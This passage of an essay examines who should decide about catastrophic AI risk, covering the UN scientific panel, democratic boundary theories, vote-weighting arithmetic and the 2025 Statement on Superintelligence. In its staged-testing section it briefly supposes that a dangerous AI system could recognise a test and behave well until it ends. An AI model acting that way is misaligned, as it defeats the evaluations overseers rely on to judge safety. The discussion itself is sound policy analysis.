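A description of a dispute also doesn't give a decision-maker a number. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that research on catastrophic AI risk typically expresses uncertainty through narrative or scenarios instead of explicit probabilities, which they say makes the research hard to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. A panel with a 10% limit would have the same difficulty.

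### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed 40 members, all with terms ending in February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports the vote as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

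The members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The panel's job is to document where scientists agree and disagree in a way that is relevant to policy, but not to recommend particular policies. It must publish an annual report and can add shorter briefs on particular subjects.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first publication, appeared on 1 July. The panel planned briefs on subjects including child safety, the environment and whether governance measures work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

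The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This rule stops one member from blocking publication, but it doesn't show readers who disagreed or about what. The panel also lists areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as how far AI increases the chance of an intentionally created pandemic. The list usefully shows gaps in the evidence, but not how members' judgments differ.

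The report's summary warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing their risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 0.1% and at 60% could both sign it. The warning is still useful because it shows that a geographically diverse group of scientists takes the danger seriously, but a government can't use it to judge whether the risk is above or below an agreed limit. The panel could help by publishing its members' estimates anonymously, with the definition of catastrophe and the reasons behind each figure.

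The appointing governments can influence the panel mainly through its membership and its mandate. The panel had full discretion over the text of its first report, so it appears to have more freedom than IPCC authors do over their summary. But all 40 terms end on the same day, which would let a majority of governments reshape the panel if they disliked its work. The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military matters, so the report leaves out autonomous weapons and military uses of chemical and biological technology. Any risk estimate from this panel would therefore have to omit some possible routes to catastrophe.

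American opposition may matter more than any of these rules. The preliminary report estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Two of the panel's members are American, but the US government voted against the appointments and could cite its vote as a reason to ignore the findings.

Agreement between the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four of its other members contributed to the 2025 safety report. The UN panel also cites the safety report.

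### Should a research conference lead instead?

Before the UN formed its panel, Bommasani proposed building scientific consensus at NeurIPS instead, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He argues that it is more open to ordinary researchers than an appointed panel and further from international politics than a summit of governments. He suggests starting with a permanent working group, a special track for papers, and public debates, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

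An obvious objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be an important but normal technology. Bommasani gives three answers:

- Climate scientists also disagreed fiercely, and reached consensus only through sustained effort.
- People who disagree about the largest questions can still agree on practical ones, such as the need for better ways to measure AI systems.
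- They can identify what is uncertain and agree on how to reduce the uncertainty.

Climate science is the weakest of these comparisons. Decades of measurements helped climate scientists converge, but nobody can measure past AI catastrophes. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration also remained far apart after eight weeks of work, though that is a short time compared with the decades the IPCC has had.

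His other two answers are more convincing because they don't require agreement about the chance of catastrophe. One of his examples is rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Some researchers support such thresholds, some think computing power is a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only alongside other measures. A conference could compare the options and identify the practical ones. It could also settle which tests of dangerous capabilities are trustworthy. The results of these tests were among the better cruxes in the adversarial collaboration, so agreement on the tests could eventually bring some estimates closer together.

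AI companies would be the most likely to capture a NeurIPS process. Bommasani acknowledges that many attendees work in the industry, and that the conference has industry representatives in its leadership and depends heavily on industry funding. He thinks NeurIPS could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest when reviewing papers. That approach may work when one reviewer has a financial stake in one paper, but it would be harder to apply when a large part of the community has a stake in whether governments restrict AI at all.

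Bommasani also warns that parallel efforts could fragment the search for consensus. This is a drawback if the aim is a single statement that governments will recognise. But a government trying to find out how uncertain the risk is would learn more from two panels that disagreed than from one that had agreed on careful wording.

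## Who is entitled to a say when everyone bears the risk?

Every procedure described so far starts with a list of participants. The UN General Assembly appointed 40 scientists and the Swiss organisers drew 40 citizens by lot, but someone had already decided who could make those appointments and whom to invite to the draw. When a decision could kill people everywhere, anyone left out can reasonably ask why.

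A group can't settle its own membership by voting, because it would first have to decide who may vote. Voting on that would raise the same question again, and so on without end. The political theorist Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in 1983 and concluded that democratic theory can't solve it.

Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate that committed democrats can disagree about who should vote. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland, while the UK government represented people in Great Britain. An old-style unionist might have wanted a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or of Northern Ireland alone, but an Irish nationalist would have thought those boundaries arbitrary. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity,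 which would raise the same dispute on a larger scale.

### Everyone whom the decision affects

The all-affected principle is the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law, that what touches all must be approved by all, and notes that many credit its modern form to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Fung and Gray illustrate the principle with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get worse storms as a result but have no democratic way to object, so they send spies, and one sends soldiers.

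*The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby 2020) points out that any full version of the principle has to specify whether it covers people whom a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, argues that counting only the people actually affected is circular, because who they are depends on what the voters choose. The electorate must therefore include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But someone also has to choose the options, and almost anything could have been on the agenda. Goodin concludes that the ideal would give virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything.

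Since this is impossible, Goodin suggests that international law could instead compensate people for the effects of decisions they had no part in. Compensation wouldn't help with extinction, which would leave nobody to pay or receive it. In the later *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) still favours an unlimited electorate in an ideal world, but argues for limits on what it may vote on.

Arrhenius thinks the principle can avoid both Whelan's regress and Goodin's conclusion. He argues that we can find out whom a decision affects by investigating, without an earlier vote. He would include in the electorate only people with something at stake in the options actually available, and give less influence to those whose interests are less likely to be at stake. Icelanders would have no say over the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they might have a say over the teachers' hair spray if the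 spray destroyed the ozone layer.

A say also needn't be a vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that if four men propose to the same woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius agrees that they shouldn't, and would give the woman a veto while leaving the suitors free to try to persuade her.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any single principle can settle who decides. A university department can reasonably leave an appointment to a small committee, even though the choice affects everyone who works there. The committee should consider their interests when it decides, but it need not include them all. By the same reasoning, a small body might be entitled to decide about AI if that arrangement best protected values such as equality, security and basic rights. People outside it would need some assurance that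 it was considering their interests, which would be hard to provide if optimists or pessimists had chosen its members.

Arrhenius's replies shrink the electorate much less for powerful AI than for a school board. If a launch could kill everyone, every living person has a stake in the options already under consideration. Optimists who expect AI to cure most diseases should agree, because that would affect everyone too. The people with a reason to disagree are those who expect AI to be an ordinary product, with neither danger nor benefit on that scale.

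If people's influence depends on how likely a decision is to affect them, the choice of voters depends on the same risk estimates that are in dispute. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% may give foreigners much less say than someone who puts it at 60%. Including too many people at first seems safer than including too few, because a group can later drop people who turn out to have nothing at stake but can't consult people a catastrophe has killed.

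### Subjects of the law and citizens of states

The main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone the law binds. The strongest argument for it is that governments force people to obey, so they owe those people some control over the rules. It would also keep the electorate fairly stable, whereas Whelan complained that the all-affected principle would require a different one for every decision.

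The all-subjected principle fits a law that restricts AI developers better than it fits the launch of an AI system. If the United States permitted a dangerous system, nobody in Kenya would be legally required to do anything, but the system could still kill people there. Arrhenius also doubts that the principle would keep the electorate small. A Swede who went to South Africa and broke its laws could be prosecuted there, so on a natural reading South African law binds everyone in the world.

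A simpler answer is to let existing states decide. They already have electoral rolls, courts and ways to remove leaders, so they can act without first solving the boundary problem. Valentini adds that democratic government can be unstable where people are deeply divided and distrust one another, which would be a serious worry for a world electorate.

When each country decides for itself, the people in most danger can be left out of the decision. Sweden built the Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament controlled the location, but Arrhenius thinks the Danes would have borne most of the burden of a serious accident. The United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so leaving decisions about AI risk to individual states could put most of the world in the Danes' position.

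Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* quotes three tests from the political theorist David Held for choosing which level of government should handle a problem: how widely it affects people across borders, how severely it affects them, and whether a lower level could deal with it. A risk of extinction is clearly widespread and severe enough for a global decision. Whether national laws could deal with it depends partly on whether developers would move abroad, as some geneticists did when Cambridge restricted their research.

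### Influence in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This principle determines both who takes part and how much each person counts. People with no stake get no vote, and equal votes suit a national election because citizens have roughly equal stakes in it.

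Suppose *I*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well an option *x* serves the interests of person *i*. In a choice between *x* and *y*, that person's vote has the weight

|*I*ᵢ(*x*) − *I*ᵢ(*y*)|.

If a policy would benefit two people by 3 each and harm a third by 10, an equal vote would approve it by two to one. A vote weighted by stakes would reject it by 10 to 6. As long as everyone votes for their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the higher total benefit, which also prevents cycles like the one between building, delaying and banning AI. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's full version can give extra weight to the interests of the worst-off. The group still needs a vote, because it may know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer.

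The result is much less useful when people disagree about the consequences. Suppose the panel of five calculated each member's stake from that member's own credences and the utilities in the earlier example. The stakes in launching rather than declining would be 9.9 for A, 9 for B, 5 for C, 10 for D and 50 for E. The panel would reject the launch by 60 to 23.9, with E holding about 60% of the total weight. This procedure is equivalent to the linear pool, which E dominates in the same way.

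To avoid this, the group could measure stakes by what each outcome would mean for a person, without using that person's estimate of its probability. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly say that strong feelings about an issue don't in themselves entitle anyone to more power.

Technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to represent other people's interests, so it doesn't justify giving experts extra votes, though they can still persuade voters. People who value democracy mainly for its accuracy might disagree, and Arrhenius notes that they could choose voters by competence instead. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) describe the same division over who should set the norms that AI systems follow. Some approaches defer to experts. Others consult everyone affected, but Steingrüber and Baum warn that these may be democratic in name only.

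### One set of opinions, six results

Suppose three countries vote on whether to launch a system now or never.

| Country | Voters | For launching | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 million | 40 million | 24 million |
| 2 | 25 million | 10 million | 15 million |
| 3 | 16 million | 6 million | 10 million |

Supporters have an average of 30 years left to live and opponents have 45. As in Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch would give everyone 1,400 years, and a failed one would kill them all immediately.

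| How the votes count | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 56 million | 49 million | Launch |
| By remaining life expectancy | 1.7 billion years | 2.2 billion years | Stop |
| By the years a successful launch would add | 76.7 billion years | 66.4 billion years | Launch |
| One vote per country | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| Country votes in proportion to population | 64 | 41 | Launch |
| Country votes in proportion to the square root of population | 8 | 9 | Stop |

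Votes could be weighted by remaining life expectancy, which is what people could lose, or by the years added, which is what they could gain. The first method favours the younger opponents. If a person's stake is instead the difference between the best and worst outcomes, it is 1,400 years for everyone, so the votes should be equal. A committee that had already seen an opinion poll could therefore decide the result by choosing how to weight the votes.

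The usual argument for square-root weights is that a voter's chance of deciding the result in their country falls only with the square root of its population. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) supports these weights with a different argument, which assumes that voters' preferences are independent and follow the same pattern everywhere. If opinion divides along national lines, weights proportional to population soon become fairer. Independent voters in countries as large as those in the example would split almost identically, but support there ranges from 37.5% to 62.5%. That favours weighting by population, which would allow the launch.

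### The seriously ill

Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and secure. They have less to lose, and many of them don't have time to wait for the risk to fall. Whether this gives them larger stakes or only different ones depends on the alternative to launching.

Suppose launching now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, a ten-year delay would reduce that to 10%, and anyone who survives the launch can expect to live another 1,400 years. A healthy young woman who is sure to survive the delay can expect 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 years from a launch now and 10 + 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,270 from a delayed one, so she has 150 years at stake. A man with one year to live can expect 1,120 years from a launch now but only one year if the group waits, so he has 1,119 at stake. If votes were weighted by years at stake,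 his would count about seven and a half times as much as hers.

If the alternative were never to launch, and she had 60 years left, her stake would be 1,060 years and his would still be 1,119. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes separately for each pair of options, so in this comparison the man would lose most of his extra influence.

In *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, Bengtson (2021) asks whether people who stand to gain from a decision have the same claim to a say as people who stand to lose. If only losses counted in a decision to launch superintelligence, a man with one year to live would have one year at stake, and a woman with 60 years left would have 60. That seems unfair to him, since missing a cure would kill him as surely as a failed launch. But counting the cure as part of his stake requires a guess about what medicine could achieve with superintelligence,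 and whoever made that guess would have great power over the vote. This is a good practical reason to keep votes equal.

People also don't always vote for the option that would give them the longest life. Bostrom notes that an old person may prefer a slower approach for the sake of a grandchild. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and so has less time to wait than most people, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

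### Children and future people

Children have a great deal at stake but can't vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let suitable trustees use a child's share of power until the child is old enough. On the main political questions, they would spread the children's share over all voters rather than give parents extra votes, because parents have no special insight into their children's long-term political interests. An even split would multiply every adult's vote by the same amount, so it would change the result only if it led adults to vote differently.

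Future people are a harder case because the decision helps determine whether they will exist. If the all-affected principle covers only people who will exist whatever the group decides, it gives no say to anyone whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. If it covers everyone who might exist, they could be so numerous that their representatives would always outvote the living.

Including future generations would probably strengthen the case for delay. Bostrom cites his own 2003 work, in which he found that even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower existential risk and future generations count. But a trustee for future people wouldn't necessarily support a permanent ban, because advanced AI might also protect humanity from other dangers. Bostrom suggests that the view behind his 2026 calculations, which leaves future people out, could be represented by one caucus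 in a moral parliament. Other delegates could speak for future generations.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would trust the whole electorate to represent future people. They think that building institutions on the assumption that today's voters have no moral interest in future generations would be insulting and might make the assumption true. Bostrom is less optimistic. He observes that voters and governments usually give little weight to people in future millennia and care relatively little about foreigners alive today.

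A dedicated representative could correct this neglect, but future people can't choose, instruct or dismiss one. In the three-country example, a representative with a little over 6% of all votes could reverse the result of the equal vote, 56 million to 49 million. One with a veto could stop every launch, so either camp could capture the decision by appointing the representative. It would be safer to let the representative demand a public assessment of how each option would affect future generations. Fung and Gray count a duty to review a decision's effects as a weaker form of influence than a vote.

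### Institutions for the whole world

In the 2025 Delphi study, experts generally gave the people most vulnerable to AI risks low to moderate responsibility for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues explain that these people lack the power to address the risks. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should have a right to deliberate on how AI systems use data, what their goals are and how people can seek redress. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a report listed on the Social Science Research Council's website, proposes connecting local deliberation to global meetings so that people's views reach the officials who negotiate there.

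A permanent global citizens' assembly would choose its members by lottery from the world's population. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) describes plans to build on a first assembly held around the 2021 UN climate conference. Davies's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* sets out several ways to apply the idea to AI. A representative assembly of 100 people would have about four Americans and 35 people from India and China, so the countries with the most advanced AI companies would not automatically dominate it.

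If everyone who bears the risk had a say, the balance between optimists and pessimists would depend on public opinion around the world. Stanford CDDRL reports a deliberative poll on AI with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The poll was part of Meta's efforts to consult the public and concerned how chatbots should develop and interact with people. Someone who welcomes friendlier chatbots may still fear extinction, so the poll is a poor guide to how the four countries differ on catastrophic risk. Pollsters who asked about that risk directly would need to test their wording in every language, given how much the question's format affected earlier estimates of extinction risk.

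Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to run a global deliberation, using their own models to draft a constitution for AI. It concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but argues that respected constitutions also began by excluding many people. This defence is weak because those exclusions were also unjust. The companies would also be organising a discussion about whether to restrict their own products.

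Governments could instead vote on behalf of their citizens, but large minorities may then have no effect on their country's vote, as with the 24 million opponents in the example's largest country. The outcome also depends on whether states must agree to allow a launch or to ban one. If every state had to approve a launch, the most worried government could block it. But a treaty banning launches would normally bind only the states that joined, so an optimistic government could stay out and go ahead.

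Some federal countries require a majority of both voters and states for major changes. In the three-country example, most voters support the launch but two of the three countries oppose it. Neither side has both majorities, so the outcome would depend on which side needed them. The launch would be stopped if it required both, but would go ahead if a ban required both.

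## Why should people who think the estimate is wrong accept the result?

Even a vote that includes everyone has losers, and with AI some of them will think the result is deadly. Suppose Nora is 90% sure that launching a particular system would kill everyone. She loses if the group votes to launch. Victor, who loses if the group votes to stop, thinks the system is safe and would prevent a tenth of all deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so Victor believes that each year of delay would mean about 6 million preventable deaths.

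Nora and Victor could each obey the decision, protest openly, or try to defeat it. To defeat it, Nora could sabotage the launch, or Victor could build the system in secret. Philosophers have looked for a reason to obey in the procedure's fairness, its tendency to get things right, and consent.

### A fair procedure

The philosopher Thomas Christiano thinks that a fair procedure can bind people even when its results are unjust. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), he argues that because people disagree deeply about justice, a society can visibly treat its members as equals only if it gives each of them an equal say, basic liberties and a minimum income. On his view, anyone who disobeys because she thinks she knows better is claiming a larger say than everyone else. He says she treats herself "like a god or the others like children" (quoted in Bleeding Heart Libertarians'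 *Judgments of Superiority*, 2016, an extract from a book that criticises democracy).

That is a good answer to Victor, whose secret project would impose his judgement on everybody. Nora could reply that she only wants to stay alive. In Christiano's view, an assembly does lose its authority over any decision that clearly violates its members' equality, such as taking away some people's right to vote, but not over other serious injustices. A launch that exposed everyone to the same danger wouldn't single Nora out, so this limit wouldn't release her from accepting the result.

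Someone who thinks the estimate is wrong would need a separate reason to disobey the result, strong enough to outweigh her duty to her fellow citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy gives the example of a vote for an unjust war, which a citizen may have an overall duty to disobey because the war would harm people elsewhere. An AI launch that endangered foreigners who had no vote looks similar.

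Victor could use an objection from Ten's *The Limits of Democratic Authority* (2011). Christiano accepts that democracy's authority weakens when a permanent minority, a group that nearly always loses votes, is treated worse than some minimum standard. Ten asks why this should protect only permanent minorities, and mentions migrants and excessively punished criminals. People who would die waiting for a cure seem to have as strong a claim to protection. But if grave harm to any group can cancel a decision's authority, the vote settles very little, because Nora and Victor disagree about which decision would cause the harm.

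### A procedure that also tends to be right

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund argues that fairness alone can't make a decision binding, because tossing a coin is as fair as voting. In his view, democratic decisions bind people partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance and is the best, or nearly the best, of those that all reasonable people could accept. He also denies that expertise gives anyone a right to rule. His question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?", applies equally to Nora and Victor.

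*Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) uses a jury as its model. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, though he can go on believing that the prisoner is innocent. Similarly, Nora can keep her estimate of 90%, and even have better grounds for it than the majority has for its own, and still have a moral duty to obey the majority's decision.

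This duty depends on the procedure doing better than chance, which is hard to show for AI. Estlund suggests judging a democracy mainly by how well it avoids six disasters: war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemics and genocide. Avoiding these well would suggest that it also decides other matters fairly well. But governments have had many famines to learn from and no AI catastrophes. Nora could agree that democracies are good at preventing famine and still doubt that a vote on an unprecedented technology would do better than chance.

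Estlund also thinks some laws, such as one that punished people by boiling them in oil, would have no authority even if they were made democratically. He doesn't offer a general theory of where the limits lie, but he allows that saving the human race might justify acting on reasons that some reasonable people reject. That comes close to Nora's case, but the majority doesn't believe the human race needs saving from this system. If her sincere belief that it does were enough to release her from accepting the result, anyone with an extreme estimate could ignore any vote.

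Victor is more like someone living under a seriously mistaken law. Estlund accepts civil disobedience against some such laws, which could justify a public protest but hardly a secret launch.

The philosopher Fabienne Peter puts more weight on results. She argues that legitimacy doesn't depend only on respecting what citizens want, and asks what follows if an elected government fails to protect its people from climate change. Both losers could appeal to this view, Nora because the government failed to protect people from AI and Victor because it failed to protect them from disease. Peter's view gives them a reason to accept a good decision, but they disagree about which decision is good.

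### Consent

John Locke held that political authority requires the consent of the people under it, given either openly or tacitly, through acts such as living in a country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports David Hume's objection that most states began in violence. Tacit consent is an even less convincing justification when the risk is extinction, because people who think the estimate is wrong can't escape the danger by emigrating.

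Thomas Hobbes thought people accept a ruler in return for protection and can never give up the right to preserve themselves. Nora could claim that right against a launch, and Victor could claim it against a ban if he were seriously ill and expected the system to cure him.

Immanuel Kant asked instead whether everyone *could* have consented to a law. Nora and Victor could ask this about the procedure before they know its result. Suppose there is a 65% chance that some developer will launch without a binding vote, and a 40% chance that a binding vote would approve a launch. By Nora's estimate, the vote lowers the risk of extinction from 0.9 × 65% = 58.5% to 0.9 × 40% = 36%. She therefore has good reason to agree to it, even though she might lose. If the vote approves a launch, she will put the risk at 90% and may be tempted to break the agreement.

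The same vote lowers the chance of the launch that Victor wants. He would have reason to consent only if he got something in return, such as more money for medical research, or if the alternative was an outright ban.

Estlund argues that refusing to consent to an authority doesn't release a person from it if the refusal is wrong. This could bind Victor, but only if somebody showed that he was wrong to refuse, and he thinks millions of lives are at stake. The philosopher John Simmons disagrees with Estlund, because he thinks only actual consent can make a particular state legitimate.

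### Can the losers win next time?

Novak (2014), in *Majority Rule*, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to why minorities comply with majority decisions. A common answer is that the losers may win later, either by reversing the decision at another vote or by finding new allies and winning on a different issue. Extinction would end both possibilities, so this answer gives Nora no reason to accept a launch.

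It also partly fails for a long delay. Victor's side could campaign for years and repeal the ban, but anyone who died in the meantime would gain nothing. For those people, the decision was as irreversible as a fatal launch, and winning other votes on taxes or schools wouldn't make up for it.

The difference is that a society survives a delay and can correct it. The group therefore has reason to be more careful about approving a launch than postponing one, but not every delay is worthwhile. By Victor's figures, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths, or 0.08% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. If only the number of people alive today counted, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 percentage points. Nora may expect a year of safety work to lower the risk by far more than that, while Victor thinks there is almost no risk to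 reduce.

### What safeguards can offer the losers

Unlike majority rule, a supermajority rule favours whatever is already in place. Requiring 80% approval for a launch helps Nora, who opposes it, while requiring 80% approval for a ban helps Victor, who wants to launch. Since a launch may be irreversible, it makes more sense to require a supermajority for launching than for extending a ban. But once 80% have approved the launch, the rule gives Nora no further protection.

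**Published reasons and dissents** let the losers check whether the group considered their evidence. This matters particularly on Christiano's view that people need to be able to *see* that their society treats them as equals. A dissent also lets Nora obey without pretending to agree, much as the mayor of Cambridge voted for the city's DNA rules but put his opposition on record. If the group later reviews its decision, it can see who predicted what. Ten suggests going further, for example with an upper house that can raise neglected arguments but can't veto the result.

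A ban that lapses after two years unless the group renews it gives Victor a fixed date on which to challenge it. Approvals can expire too, which helps with a training run or a supervised trial but not once a dangerous system has escaped. Frequent votes are also risky for Nora because, as with repeated lotteries, each one is another chance to approve a launch by mistake.

A developer could train a system, test it in isolation and then release it to a few users, stopping at any stage if the system met a condition that both sides had agreed was alarming. Suppose a safe system passes each of several tests 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 20% of the time. Each pass would multiply Nora's odds of catastrophe by 0.2 / 0.9. One pass would lower her estimate from 90% to 67%, two to 31%, and three to 9%, just under the panel's 10% limit.

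Staging is the most promising of these safeguards because it could change Nora's mind instead of only requiring her to tolerate the result. It could also give Victor some supervised medical uses early. But the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that a dangerous system can't recognise a test and behave well until it is over. The two sides would also have to agree on the tests in advance, but in the adversarial collaboration the sceptics and the concerned group mostly wanted different evidence. Even if the system passed every test, the final release would carry some risk.

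Someone must also enforce the stopping conditions. Christiano would let courts overturn democratic decisions that violate equality, provided they reliably strike down those decisions and no others. A court could likewise check whether a developer ran the agreed tests, but judges have no special ability to estimate the risk.

If the launch is delayed, a government could compensate companies for lost business and fund other medical research. The research might save some of the people Victor worries about, but the government can't compensate those who die. Nobody could compensate Nora after an extinction, so any money meant for her side would have to fund safety research before the launch.

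### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The Statement sets no end date for the ban and doesn't specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met.

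The condition about scientists requires a panel or survey to establish whether a consensus exists. In effect, it is a supermajority rule for experts, with a ban as the default. A fairly small number of scientists who doubt that the technology is safe could prevent a broad consensus, and whoever decides which scientists count also has power. In the panel of five, A, B and C put the risk below 10%, but three against two isn't a broad consensus. Even C, at 5%, might hesitate to say that a launch "will be done safely", and the Statement sets no limit on acceptable risk.

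Testing the condition about public support would take a poll, a referendum or a citizens' panel, and these could give different answers. The condition gives power to ordinary people, but also to whoever chooses the method and words the question. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64% of people agreed with the Statement in the organisers' polling and 5% supported the status quo. A comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describes the 64% as people who thought that developers should first prove superhuman AI safe, which isn't quite the same as supporting this particular ban. If "strong" support meant two-thirds, the ban itself would fall just short at 64%.

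Either condition could be met without the other. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, lists job losses, lost freedoms and threats to national security as concerns alongside extinction. Scientists might agree that a system was under control, and the public might still reject it because it would put most people out of work. If the public were enthusiastic but scientists remained divided, the ban would stay. Both conditions would therefore protect Nora. Victor would get no expiry date for the ban and no compensation.

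The institute also complains that companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". That is a reasonable objection to a launch that would endanger everyone, but a ban would also bind people who never agreed to it. The Statement requires public support for lifting the ban but does not specify what support a government would need to impose one. The best defence of this difference is that a government can reverse a ban more easily than a launch.

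Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*. Ball takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, but a month before the Statement he had argued that most proposals for governing AI were premature. He prefers measures that would be useful however the technology develops, such as several layers of technical defences. His argument is a good reason not to build a permanent institution around one forecast, but a less persuasive reason to wait if the first clear evidence of danger could be a catastrophe.

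The ban could also make its own scientific condition impossible to meet, because researchers may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built and tested something close to it. An exception for staged, supervised research might solve this problem, but the government would have to choose who could do it, and those developers would gain a great advantage over everyone else.

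The Statement's introduction says it aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it would be unfair to expect it to be as detailed as a law. A law would have to name the bodies that judged each condition, set a maximum risk and fix dates for review. Nora would lose little from regular reviews if the ban stayed in force until both conditions were met, and the reviews would give Victor a chance to show that the delay was causing more deaths than it prevented.
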